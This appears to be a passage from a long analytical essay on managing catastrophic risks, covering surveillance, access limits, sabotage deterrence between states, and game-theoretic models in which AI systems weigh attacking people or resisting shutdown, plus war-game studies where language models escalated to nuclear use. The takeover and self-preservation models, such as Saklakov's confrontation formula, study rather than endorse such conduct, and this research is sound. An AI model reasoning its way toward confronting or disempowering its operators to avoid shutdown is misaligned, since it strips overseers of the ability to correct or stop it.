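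An enforcer with this much power may become the main danger. If it stops 90 per cent of attempts in the example, the yearly risk of ruin from everyone else falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. But if the enforcer has a 1 per cent yearly chance of causing ruin, the total risk is 1.1 per cent, which is higher than with no enforcer. These figures leave out the harm that a tyranny would do short of ruin.

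Miller, Peterson and Duettmann argue that great power attracts people who want to misuse it, and that if good people hold it, others will try to seize it from them or blackmail them. Something close to this happened in August 1991, when, Bostrom notes, the plotters of the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev at one point held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases.

Ćirković adds that oppression may create more people who want destruction. He names this effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who suffers in China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade Earth. A novel is weak evidence, but the effect wouldn't have to be large to matter. If surveillance stopped half of all attempts but its abuses doubled the number of people making them, as many attempts would go ahead as without it.

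The transition could be dangerous too. Miller and his co-authors warn that states might attack to stop a world government from taking over. *The Singleton Paradox* describes a similar danger with a "singleton", an AI system that makes the central decisions for whole organisations or societies. A singleton could end war, or it could set off a catastrophic war between those who have one and those trying to build one.

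In reply, Bostrom proposes dividing control of the system. Under what he calls "structured transparency", the system would operate only with the permission of several independent parties and reveal only what each decision required. Miller and his co-authors mention the researcher Ben Garfinkel's comparison with a bomb-sniffing dog, which reports explosives in a bag but reveals nothing else about the bag's contents.

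Designers have to choose how many permissions to require. Suppose each of three keyholders has a 10 per cent chance of agreeing to an abuse and a 5 per cent chance of failing to respond in an emergency.

| Permissions required | Chance that an abuse goes ahead | Chance that the system fails in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 27% | 0.01% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.1% | 14% |

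Requiring two of the three seems a sensible compromise, but it gives much less protection if one government can pressure two of them.

The political problem is harder, because anyone able to build a restrained system can usually build an unrestrained one and will often find it more useful. William Binney developed a prototype called ThinThread at the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications for the American government. ThinThread would decrypt data about a person only after a judge found probable cause. The agency cancelled it in favour of a programme without those protections.

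### Limiting access

Access limits reduce the number of agents that can act, so they work whatever the agents want. They have worked well for nuclear weapons. Only nine states have them, and as far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has ever had one. Making the fissile material for a bomb takes large plants that inspectors can recognise, and ordinary people have no use for the material.

Biology is harder to control because the equipment an attacker would need also has many good uses. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories wouldn't need their own machines. Laboratories could also check the backgrounds of people who work with dangerous organisms. Scarce materials and skills also force attackers to work in groups, which makes their plots easier to discover. If each member of a group has a 10 per cent chance of giving the plot away,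 a plot by 20 people has an 88 per cent chance of being discovered, compared with 10 per cent for a lone attacker.

But techniques get cheaper and secrets leak. Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, argues in *d/acc* (2025) that holding technology back is unstable, because whoever cheats most gets ahead. He counts nuclear non-proliferation as a success so far but thinks such strategies cannot work forever. He also points out that governments usually exempt their own armed forces when they regulate a dangerous technology.

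Even a temporary limit on access to a weapon can be worthwhile if a defence is on the way. Suppose a new weapon would bring a 10 per cent yearly risk of ruin once it was widely available, and a defence will be ready in ten years. If the weapon spreads at once, the chance of surviving until the defence is ready is 35 per cent. If access limits delay the spread by seven years, the chance is 73 per cent. If no defence ever arrives, the limits only postpone the danger.

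Kimi K3.1 Pro, an AI model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in October 2026, shows how much one such limit achieved. The model is open-weight, which means anyone can download it and run it without supervision. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data to make it less useful to hackers. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's test of the model's ability to exploit real software flaws.

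| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the cyberattack material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent of tasks. This could matter most for attacks that need several successes in a row. If an attack took five independent steps, each as hard as a typical task in the test, its chance of success would fall from 61 to 35 per cent.

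But an attacker can try again, or train the downloaded model on the missing material. An attacker can also use DeepSeek's model instead, so the cuts lowered the best score available from these open models by only 4.8 points. The cuts also cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3. More people can therefore probably now carry out a serious cyberattack with an open model, though the increase is smaller than it would have been without the cuts. If the cuts prove too small, Moonshot cannot recall downloaded copies.

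### Defence and resilience

Defence limits damage even when nobody knows who the attackers are or what they want, so it also helps against accidents. In his essay "My techno-optimism", Buterin proposed "defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that protect people more than they help attackers and that don't concentrate power in a central authority. He welcomed fast technological progress but wanted more caution about AI (Fortune, 2023).

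In *d/acc*, Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042. Pocket devices detect the virus in the air, most buildings filter their air, and laboratories everywhere can make a vaccine from published instructions. About 60 per cent of people wear masks when their device detects the virus and stay at home if they test positive, and the outbreak dies out within two months.

Imperfect measures could plausibly combine to end an outbreak, even if the police never find whoever released the virus. Suppose each case would normally cause four others, filtered air halves that to two, and 60 per cent of people avoid passing the virus on at all. Each case then causes 0.8 others on average, so an outbreak that starts with 100 cases ends after about 500 in total. Without these measures, the fifth round of infection alone would add over 100,000.

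Incentives still help here, because most of the people who maintain defences can be deterred. Buterin suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI system takes it over and uses it to do catastrophic harm. A hospital or power company would then have a reason to secure its computers, even if the attacker could not be deterred.

Defence may still come too late. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (Otto and SammyDMartin, 2025) considers two kinds of AI takeover. In one, AI systems gradually become part of the world's infrastructure before striking together. In the other, an AI system attacks suddenly, before anyone has deployed it, through weaknesses that already exist. Otto and SammyDMartin argue that defensive AI is at a disadvantage because it has to obey the law. For example, it could not break into a stranger's computer to fix a flaw, but an attacker could break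 in to exploit it.

Buterin is most persuaded by a related objection that if very powerful AI is only a few years away, there may not be time to build good defences, so the world must also slow down the dangerous technology. His first answer is liability. If that proved too weak, he would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would run only if they received weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The same signatures would work for every chip, so nobody could exempt a favoured company. This access limit would allow more time to build defences, and it would give each body a veto over the world's AI industry.

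Other states may also see defences as a threat, sometimes correctly. A missile shield can make war more likely by weakening a rival's ability to retaliate, while air filters help an attacker very little. Vaccines fall in between, because a state that alone had a vaccine could release the disease without harming its own people. Sharing the vaccine therefore makes everyone safer. Miller and his co-authors cite a similar case in accident prevention, in which the United States offered other nuclear states its technology for preventing unauthorised launches.

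Their own main proposal, a "multipolar active shield", is more ambitious. It would use sensors and robots to detect and stop attacks automatically. Many parties would control separate parts of it, and if one part went rogue, the others together could stop it. They want everyone to deploy it at the same time, since a party that deployed first could dominate the rest, and fear of this could start a war. They write of this danger, "We have no simple answer to this problem." They also fear that the shield could amount to a permanent military takeover. It therefore has much the same weakness as a single enforcer, at least until several parties control working parts of it. Clean air, secure software and shared vaccines avoid that problem, so they are a better place to start.

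### Common oversight at the end of 2026

Governments have so far agreed on places to discuss AI and on a source of shared evidence. On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he spoke at an AI safety summit in Barbados and also wanted countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

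The next day he told the Security Council that two UN bodies could help, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The Global Dialogue on AI Governance lets every country take part, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives them all the same evidence. He also said that only humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The independent oversight he called for does not exist yet.

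The United States has taken a different course. In September, President Trump brought together leading executives, who signed an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). The industry is divided. Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have called for a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to go ahead at full speed.

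The Barbados summit also called for more investment in AI in poorer countries, and participants proposed regional pools of shared processors. The pools would give more people access to powerful computing, but a pool's operator can see who is using it and refuse dangerous work, which is harder with privately owned machines.

A year would be quick for an agreement of this kind. Bostrom points out that the superpowers achieved only limited disarmament during decades of Cold War, despite an obvious threat of annihilation. Even if states agree on a testing regime in time, it could check models only before their release, so it would not affect people who already have a capable open model on their own computers.

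## Apply the tests to rival AI developers and to AI systems

States competing to build superintelligence may each fear that the winner could dominate or destroy the rest. People and advanced AI systems may come to fear the same of each other. In both rivalries, one side could gain power much faster than either superpower did during the Cold War.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a way to deter states from seeking dominance through AI, which they call "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction. If one state makes an aggressive bid for dominance, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. Because every state can foresee this, none should think the attempt worthwhile.

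A rival would begin with spying and covert sabotage, for example by getting an insider to tamper with the training data. If that failed, it could openly attack the computers that run a data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, fire missiles at the building. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI projects are so easy to sabotage that the great powers are already in this position.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, breaks the deterrence argument into three steps for the case where the United States is ahead: China expects an American superintelligence to disempower it, China therefore resorts to sabotage, and the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. If each step had an 80 per cent chance of holding, given the ones before it, the whole argument would have only about a 50 per cent chance. IAPS also separates the claim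 that states are already in this position from the claim that they should try to stay in it, advancing slowly together under the threat of sabotage; a government could accept the first claim and reject the second.

In one respect, sabotage is a more believable threat than nuclear retaliation, because a state that sabotages a rival's project in time protects itself.

But the penalty is much smaller, since a state whose data centre fails loses only money and time. If that loss is a fifth of what dominance would be worth, the earlier condition for deterrence requires rivals to have at least an 83 per cent chance of stopping the project. A 90 per cent chance of noticing it in time and a 90 per cent chance of then stopping it would not be enough, since the combined chance is only 81 per cent.

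### What the threat requires

Hendrycks and colleagues answered some objections in the original paper, and Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered others in an essay later in 2025.

| What rivals need | Why they may not have it | Defenders' answer |
|---|---|---|
| A view of the project's progress | Satellites can't photograph an advance in software | Spies and hackers can get inside AI companies |
| An agreed line that no state may cross | AI improves by degrees | Fully automated AI research can serve as the line |
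| Targets they can damage | A state could bury its data centres | Digging takes extra years and costs far more, and insiders and hackers remain a threat |
| The will to act | Only missiles may be able to stop a hardened project, and they could start a war | Cyberattacks would usually be enough, and remote sites would limit deaths |

The answer about the agreed line seems the weakest, because AI companies that pursue recursive self-improvement can hand over their research to AI one task at a time. So one state may think its researchers are still in charge when its rival thinks they are not.

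In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that this kind of uncertainty makes miscalculation more likely in the period before AGI. She concludes that faster development could make the world more stable by shortening that period. But it would also leave rivals less time to find out what the leader was doing, so the shorter period might be just as dangerous overall.

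In the same collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not end mutual nuclear vulnerability. If he is right, a state that loses the race could still retaliate against an attack, so it would have much less reason to sabotage the winner. The belief that superintelligence brings dominance therefore matters a great deal, because it gives states a reason to race and, Katzke and Futerman argue, makes a great-power war more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a preventive war is especially plausible if the leader cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others.

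If AI projects are hardened, sabotage could become too dangerous to attempt, or it could start a war. Suppose a state counts losing the race as a loss of 10 and a nuclear war as a loss of 100. If it thinks a rival's project has an even chance of bringing dominance, its expected loss from doing nothing is 5. A missile strike that is sure to destroy the project is then worthwhile only if the chance of it starting a nuclear war is below 5 per cent. If a state protects its data centres from hackers but not from missiles, its rivals must judge whether the risk of a strike starting a nuclear war is that low.

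MAIM therefore works best if data centres stay vulnerable, much as McNamara thought cities should. But rivals may still strike too early. Suppose they have a 90 per cent chance of stopping the leader's project this year but only a 60 per cent chance next year, because the leader will use its own AI to improve its defences. If deterrence requires an 83 per cent chance, the threat will deter the leader this year but not next year. The leader therefore gains by waiting, and its rivals have a reason to attack now, before it has done anything they threatened to punish.

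In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr objects that MAIM would keep states in constant danger of a pre-emptive attack. He would rely instead on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour resilience. They want the United States to prepare to withstand whatever the race brings, without trying to win it or slow it down. Resilience makes a missile strike less tempting. If it reduced the harm of losing the race from 10 to 4, the strike in the example would be worthwhile only if the chance of nuclear war were below 2 per cent. Resilience would not help against a superintelligence that could overwhelm any defence.

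### When sabotage pays whatever the rival does

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China. In the first version of the model, the two states play once, and mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth. But the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and in the dominant equilibrium each state sabotages the other.

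Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will keep the peace, but in Root's first model the states actually sabotage each other. A threat restrains a state only if the state can avoid the penalty by holding back. If its rival benefits from sabotage either way, the state will be sabotaged even if it holds back, so it gains nothing by restraint.

Root then adds three complications: "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated dealings, and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Each makes the rivalry more intense and less stable. Repeated dealings can have this effect if sabotage today leaves a rival behind for years, because a side that cares more about the future then has more reason to attack.

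Cooperation becomes possible in Root's last version, which includes dangers that accumulate, such as misuse, misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that people don't want) and the spread of dangerous AI to others. The two states could then have reason to cooperate on preventing that spread. As in the models by Tan and by Abraham and colleagues, danger can restrain a state only if the state's own restraint reduces that danger. Accumulating risks probably meet this condition, because each step a state forgoes keeps the total lower.

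### People and AI systems in a prisoner's dilemma

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) applies similar reasoning to people and misaligned AI systems. It considers moderately powerful systems, which have some chance, but no guarantee, of escaping or defeating human control.

Under present law, a company owns its AI system and may delete or retrain it. The company has a reason to replace a system whose goals overlap with its own by 40 per cent, because one with 80 per cent overlap would be worth much more to it. A system that is replaced can no longer pursue its goals, so it has a reason to resist, and the government would take the company's side. The system's enemies may therefore include everyone who would help to shut it down. A limited attack would let the victim regroup and hit back, so each side would try to disable the other permanently.

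People's payoff comes first in this table.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **People leave AI alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. The exact figures are arbitrary, but their order reflects assumptions, including that attacking first is a large advantage and that the winner can use what the loser leaves behind.

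Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening AI systems with legal penalties would add little, because a system that already expects deletion has almost nothing left to lose. They think a legal right not to be shut down arbitrarily would also do little, because people could not convincingly promise to respect it as the systems grew more powerful. The two sides couldn't rely on a contract not to destroy each other either, because if one side broke it, the other might not survive to sue and there might be no court left to enforce it.

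They propose instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations can. For example, an AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. Without a court, this deal is a small prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gets 3 if both keep the deal, 1 if neither does, and 5 if it alone cheats. If a court makes the cheater pay damages and legal costs, cheating yields only 2, and both sides do better by keeping the deal. Courts can enforce many deals of this size, and the prospect of further deals gives both sides a reason not to destroy each other.

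In their payoffs, a lone attack yields 5,000 and peace yields 3,000, so future trade must be worth more than 2,000 to each side to make peace better than a lone attack. That much trade turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which a side that expects an attack still does better to attack too, because it gets 1,000 instead of 0. By the stricter test for agents that are unsure of each other, peace must be worth more than 6,000, so trade must add more than 3,000. If trade is worth 100 a year to each side, the two conditions require discount factors above 0.95 and about 0.97. Fairly patient agents could meet either condition, provided the trade continues.

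Rights would also make penalties more useful. An AI system that owns property and can pursue its goals has something to lose, so a fine may restrain it. But the same property could help it prepare an attack. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this danger and argue that, where the rights make any difference, their expected effect is to make people safer.

### When AI systems need people less

A 2025 extension of the model changes how much the two sides depend on each other. The last two rows of the table have a single developer in place of people in general.

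| Situation | AI's payoff from a lone attack | People's payoff from a lone attack | Each side's payoff from peace | Is peace an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5,000 | 5,000 | 3,000 | No |
| Moderate dependence | 4,000 | 3,000 | 3,500 | No |
| Deep dependence | 3,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | Yes |
| New AI system and its developer | 1,500 | 2,000 | 4,000 | Yes |
| The same system once it can survive alone | 5,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | No |

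When dependence is moderate, AI helps to run supply chains and power grids, but people still control the power stations and data centres. People now prefer keeping the peace to attacking first, but the AI system does not, so people expect an attack and attack too. Dependence therefore keeps the peace only if it restrains both sides.

With deep dependence, the AI system needs people to maintain its hardware and build more of it. It does best by holding back unless it thinks people are more than 67 per cent likely to attack, and people do best by holding back unless they think the AI system is more than 80 per cent likely to attack. This peace also passes the stricter test for agents that are unsure of each other.

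This peace may not last. A new AI system depends on its developer for computing power, money and technical support. As it learns to maintain itself and finds other partners, its payoff from a lone attack rises from 1,500 to 5,000, and peace stops being an equilibrium. A developer that expects this has a reason to shut the system down while shutdown is still possible. If both sides know when the dependence will end, peace may break down before that date, as cooperation does in a repeated game with a known last round.

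Salib and Goldstein think people could remain useful trading partners for a long time, even to AI systems that do everything better, because of comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can make 100 discoveries or 10 repairs, and a person can make one discovery or one repair. The system gives up 10 discoveries for each repair it does itself, while the person gives up only one. Both gain if the person does a repair in exchange for more than one discovery but fewer than 10.

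Trading is therefore better for the system than ignoring people, but it may not be better than seizing what people use. If the energy and land that support a person for an hour could run another AI system for an hour, seizing them would provide 10 repairs, while trading provides only one. Comparative advantage helps keep the peace only while AI systems would lose a lot by conquering people, or while people supply something the systems can't replace.

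### When it pays to confront people

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, looks at the choice from the AI system's side. The system gets a reward of 1 in every period in which it runs. In each period, people shut it down for good with probability *p*. It can instead confront them, which means permanently removing their power to shut it down. Confrontation costs it *C* and that period's reward, and it always succeeds. With a discount factor of δ, the two choices are worth:

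Cooperating: 1/(1 − δ(1 − *p*))

Confronting: δ/(1 − δ) − *C*

Δ is the value of confronting minus the value of cooperating. If Δ is positive, the system does better by confronting people. The next table gives the highest cost at which confronting is better when δ is 0.99. Saklakov calculated the first row, and the others follow from his formula.

| Chance of shutdown per period | Confrontation pays if it costs less than |
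|---|---|
| 1% | 48.7 |
| 0.1% | 8.0 |
| 0.01% | Confrontation never pays |

Less patient systems are less dangerous in this model. If the discount factor δ is 0.9, a system facing a 10 per cent chance of shutdown in each period will confront people only if the loss from doing so is below about 3.7.

Fear on one side can create the danger that side expects. A system that faces a penalty of 20 for confronting its operators stays peaceful if the chance of shutdown is 0.1 per cent. If nervous operators raise that chance to 1 per cent, the system does better to confront them. Operators who foresee this may decide to shut it down at once.

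Saklakov concludes that no stable peace exists if Δ is zero or more, because people who know this will shut the system down before it can act. If Δ is negative and both sides know it, peace can be an equilibrium. But a negative Δ does not guarantee peace, because people may not be able to verify it. Saklakov points out that working out what a complex system would do can be computationally intractable. His proof is informal, and his conclusion is doubtful when Δ is exactly zero. The system would then gain nothing by switching to confrontation, so peace would be an equilibrium by the usual definition if people were willing to trust the system.

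Two of the model's simplifications affect its results in opposite directions. First, the model leaves out the possibility that a failed takeover leads to shutdown. That risk would make peace easier, because the system in the first row would need at least a 51 per cent chance of success to gain from an attempt, even at zero cost. Second, the model assumes that a takeover brings no extra resources. If a takeover raised the system's reward by 10 per cent, the system would gain from confrontation at any cost below 8.9, even if people never shut it down. Reassuring an AI system about its survival may therefore not be enough if it also wants people's resources.

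*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) responds to the worry that giving AI systems rights would make it illegal to switch off a dangerous one. It argues that courts could balance AI rights against safety through due process, as they do when human rights conflict. Due process might also make conflict less likely, because a peaceful system has reason to fear being shut down despite behaving well. In Saklakov's model, if hearings reduced the chance of such a shutdown from 1 per cent per period to 0.01 per cent, the system would no longer gain from confrontation. People could still switch off a system that threatened them, but the hearings would have to be fast enough to stop it in time.

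### Bargaining while power shifts

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* starts from the fact that war destroys things both sides want. Suppose a war between people and AI systems would destroy a fifth of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. War is then worth 40 per cent of the total to each, so both prefer any division that gives them more than that. But if AI systems put their chance of winning at 70 per cent and people put theirs at 60 per cent, they expect 56 and 48 per cent from war, which add up to more than the total, so no division can give both sides what they expect.

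Goldstein thinks such disagreement is especially likely here. Nobody has ever fought a war of this kind, and an AI system's test scores are a poor guide to how it would fare in one. People may also assume that AI systems will always obey, and so see no need to bargain with them.

Bargains also become harder to keep when AI systems gain power quickly, because people can't trust them to honour today's terms once they are stronger. Goldstein therefore proposes limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and ruling out recursive self-improvement. States racing each other will find such limits hard to accept, so rivalry between developers also makes peace with AI systems harder.

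Some bargains would themselves change who is stronger. An AI system that accepts an off-switch weakens its position in every later negotiation, and one that wins the right to improve itself strengthens its position. A compromise on either point would reduce the shift in power but not eliminate it.

If humans and AI systems went to war, they might find it hard to limit the fighting. Human enemies often observe limits that both sides can recognise without discussion, such as stopping at a coastline or not using nuclear weapons. Each side also spares the other's civilians partly to protect its own. AI systems may have no civilians or cities to protect, and their data centres may be inside human cities. Goldstein suggests giving them a territory, perhaps Antarctica. He also adapts Szilard's idea of publishing a "price list", which would match each human city with a computing cluster. Both ideas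 would give AI systems something to lose in a limited war, but a territory could also help them prepare for a larger one.

In *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, Mossakowski and Grass (2026) think that trying to keep control of AI could provoke a conflict. They cite the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig, who argues that even a brief period in which people and AGI can harm each other could push them into war. Mossakowski and Grass also argue that people won't be able to enforce an equilibrium once AI systems surpass them. They would therefore reduce human control gradually, as parents do with a growing child. This could make an AI system less afraid of shutdown, but if its goals are dangerous, people would be giving up their means of stopping it. It would be safer to give up control only as fast as people learn to tell whether a system's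 goals are dangerous.

### Many AI systems

Saklakov conjectures that a single AI system with a Δ of zero or more could bring conflict to a world with several AI systems. The first to attack would force the others to respond, and the conflict would spread. He doesn't prove this. It is easy to accept if a takeover always succeeds, as in his model, but other AI systems might be able to resist one. For example, the earlier system that faces a 1 per cent chance of shutdown has a Δ of about 29 if confrontation costs it 20. If other systems would defend people and raise that cost to 60, its Δ would fall to about −11, although its goals would be the same. Developers therefore can't calculate one system's Δ without knowing what the others would do.

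The others might also join the attack. Salib and Goldstein note that copies of a system with identical goals may act as a single agent, in which case none of them would defend people against the rest. Goldstein suggests building AI systems with many different designs to make it harder for them to unite. Saklakov adds that one misaligned system might attack people first to gain an advantage over another, and that rival groups of people might bid for a system's loyalty. This bidding could draw an AI system into a human war even if it had no conflict with humanity.

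AI systems may have their own reasons to want peace. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes a social contract under which an AI system would own its weights and the computing resources it needs. It argues that the contract would benefit AI systems by protecting them from one another as well as from people. In Hobbes's theory, people accept a common power for much the same reason. A system that can't be sure of remaining the strongest may want courts and property rights to survive in case it needs them later. This reason doesn't apply to a system that is confident of staying ahead. Weaker systems could also agree to protect one another while leaving people out.

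Suppose people and two AI systems share resources worth 12, and any two of the three can overpower the third. From an equal split of 4 each, the AI systems could join forces and take 6 each. People could then offer one of them 7 and keep 5, and the other could respond by offering people 6. No division is secure, because two of the three can always do better by changing it. The outcome may depend on who can make binding promises. Two AI systems might be able to make their cooperation depend on reading each other's code, but they can't read a government's intentions that way. People get nothing if the two systems can commit to an even split before people can make a believable offer.

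If the two AI systems don't trust each other, people may be like the worst shot in the three-person duel, whom the other two leave alone at first. That helps people only if they can survive a fight between the AI systems.

AI systems' ability to copy themselves makes any agreement with them harder to design. *Against Coercion* leaves open how to count digital agents that can multiply, and Goldstein suggests letting AI systems take part in democratic politics. If each copy had a vote and a claim to computing resources, a system could win elections and acquire property by copying itself. The copies could instead share one vote and one claim, but then they would have to settle any disagreements among themselves, and a copy that lost out might have as much reason to fight as a system with no rights.

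## Test how AI agents behave when they can destroy each other

Most of the arguments about AI systems so far assume that a system takes the option with the highest payoff. Researchers can check how real systems behave by putting language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in charge of imaginary countries and recording their choices. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues began this work in 2024 and found that several models tended to escalate simple conflicts.

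### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a longer test in which Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Newer models have since replaced all three. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Each turn, each player assessed the situation, forecast the other's move, announced what it intended to do and then privately chose what it would actually do. Neither saw the other's choice until both had chosen. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender, through sanctions and conventional war, to all-out nuclear attack. The nuclear options began with announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. Choosing any of them carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident that escalated the choice by up to three steps. Only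 the player whose choice had been escalated knew it was an accident.

| Model | Games in which it reached tactical nuclear use | Games in which it reached threats against cities | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

The win counts exclude games that models played against copies of themselves. In 95 per cent of games, at least one side reached or passed the level of tactical nuclear use. Two of the steps above that level are threats, so the share of games with an actual nuclear strike may be somewhat lower. In about 650 choices, no model picked any of the eight options for conceding or withdrawing. The mildest option any model chose was to return its forces to their starting positions, which models did 7 per cent of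 the time. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents twice turned less extreme choices by GPT-5.2 into it.

Only 27 per cent of 285 threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that" led the opponent to de-escalate in the next turn. Payne treats the rest as failures, but some may have worked, because they include cases where the opponent stayed at the same level and might otherwise have escalated. The true failure rate could therefore be well below 73 per cent, though the frequent use of nuclear weapons suggests that it was still high.

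Deadlines seemed to change behaviour most. With a deadline, Claude's win rate fell from 100 to 33 per cent and GPT-5.2's rose from 0 to 75 per cent. Without one, GPT-5.2's opponents learned to exploit its restraint. In one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns, then ordered several tactical nuclear strikes on the 19th, and an accident escalated them into all-out war. Gemini had just forecast a conventional attack. Early restraint is poor evidence of how an agent will act near the end, as in any repeated game with a known last round.

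The samples are small, however. If deadlines made no difference, swings as large as Claude's and GPT-5.2's, in either direction, would each still occur by chance about 6 per cent of the time. The two swings also partly reflect the same results, because three of Claude's four losses under a deadline were to GPT-5.2.

### What the rules rewarded

The scoring may explain much of the aggression and the refusal to concede. Territory moved towards the side that chose the more escalatory option, in proportion to the gap between the two choices, and a lead of five points won the game. A player that made a concession therefore lost ground unless its rival conceded at least as much. One side's gain was always the other's loss, so two players who kept the peace gained nothing by it, whereas mutual restraint benefits both sides in the games used throughout the earlier sections.

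Two other rules favoured nuclear use. A threat to destroy cities had its full effect on territory only after someone had used a tactical nuclear weapon. The outcome counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war in the same turn, so an agent that launched alone could win. This second rule is close to a world without a secure second strike, so the tournament gives little evidence of how the same models would act if any attacker faced certain ruin.

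The deadlines also came with their own stories. In one, the models read that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated would be annihilated. In another, they read that defeat would end their nation's independence and that they must consider all options. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from the effect of its story. The models also read that one of the two leaders was unpredictable and tolerant of risk. Each model played both leaders and kept its own style, so the roles probably don't explain the differences between models, but they may have made all the models more aggressive.

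### Players that found a way out

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got a very different result. Their AI players set their own aims while leading two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, in a crisis over a disputed border. The crisis led to some nuclear demonstrations but no war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third case, they told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

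They suggest that escalation comes from the objectives a game sets rather than the models' own dispositions. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie had blamed the models' training text, which contains far more about coercion and nuclear strategy than about calming a crisis. Both explanations could be right, since an instruction to win might lead a model to draw on that text.

League and Dawson ran each case only a few times, but their peaceful cases show that AI players' rate of nuclear use isn't always close to 100 per cent. If nuclear use were 95 per cent likely in every game, three runs in a row would be peaceful only about once in 8,000 attempts. But a few runs can't show that the risk is low, because even with a 30 per cent risk, three runs would all end peacefully about a third of the time.

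Their set-up differed from Payne's in at least two ways. Their players had no assigned goal in the first two cases, and they described their moves freely instead of picking from a menu as his did.

| | Free choice of moves | Menu of moves |
|---|---|---|
| **No assigned goal** | League and Dawson's first two cases: no nuclear attack | Neither study tried this |
| **Rules or instructions that reward winning** | League and Dawson's third case: nuclear use | Payne: tactical nuclear level reached in 95% of games |

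The left-hand column gives some evidence that goals matter, because the menu was absent throughout. The menu's effect is still unknown. A list with many military options might lead a model to escalate when it would otherwise have proposed talks. Running the missing combination would test this.

### Testing one decision at a time

Long games are expensive to run, so other researchers test many single decisions instead. *GT-HarmBench*, mentioned earlier, tested 15 models on 1,535 scenarios. Each model played both sides, without communication. The score is the share of cases in which the model reached the outcome with the highest total payoff, and the average was 61 per cent. These are the results for the three games that matter most here.

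| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 92% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 87% | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 91% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 91% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 87% | 26% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 54% | 20% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 77% | 57% |

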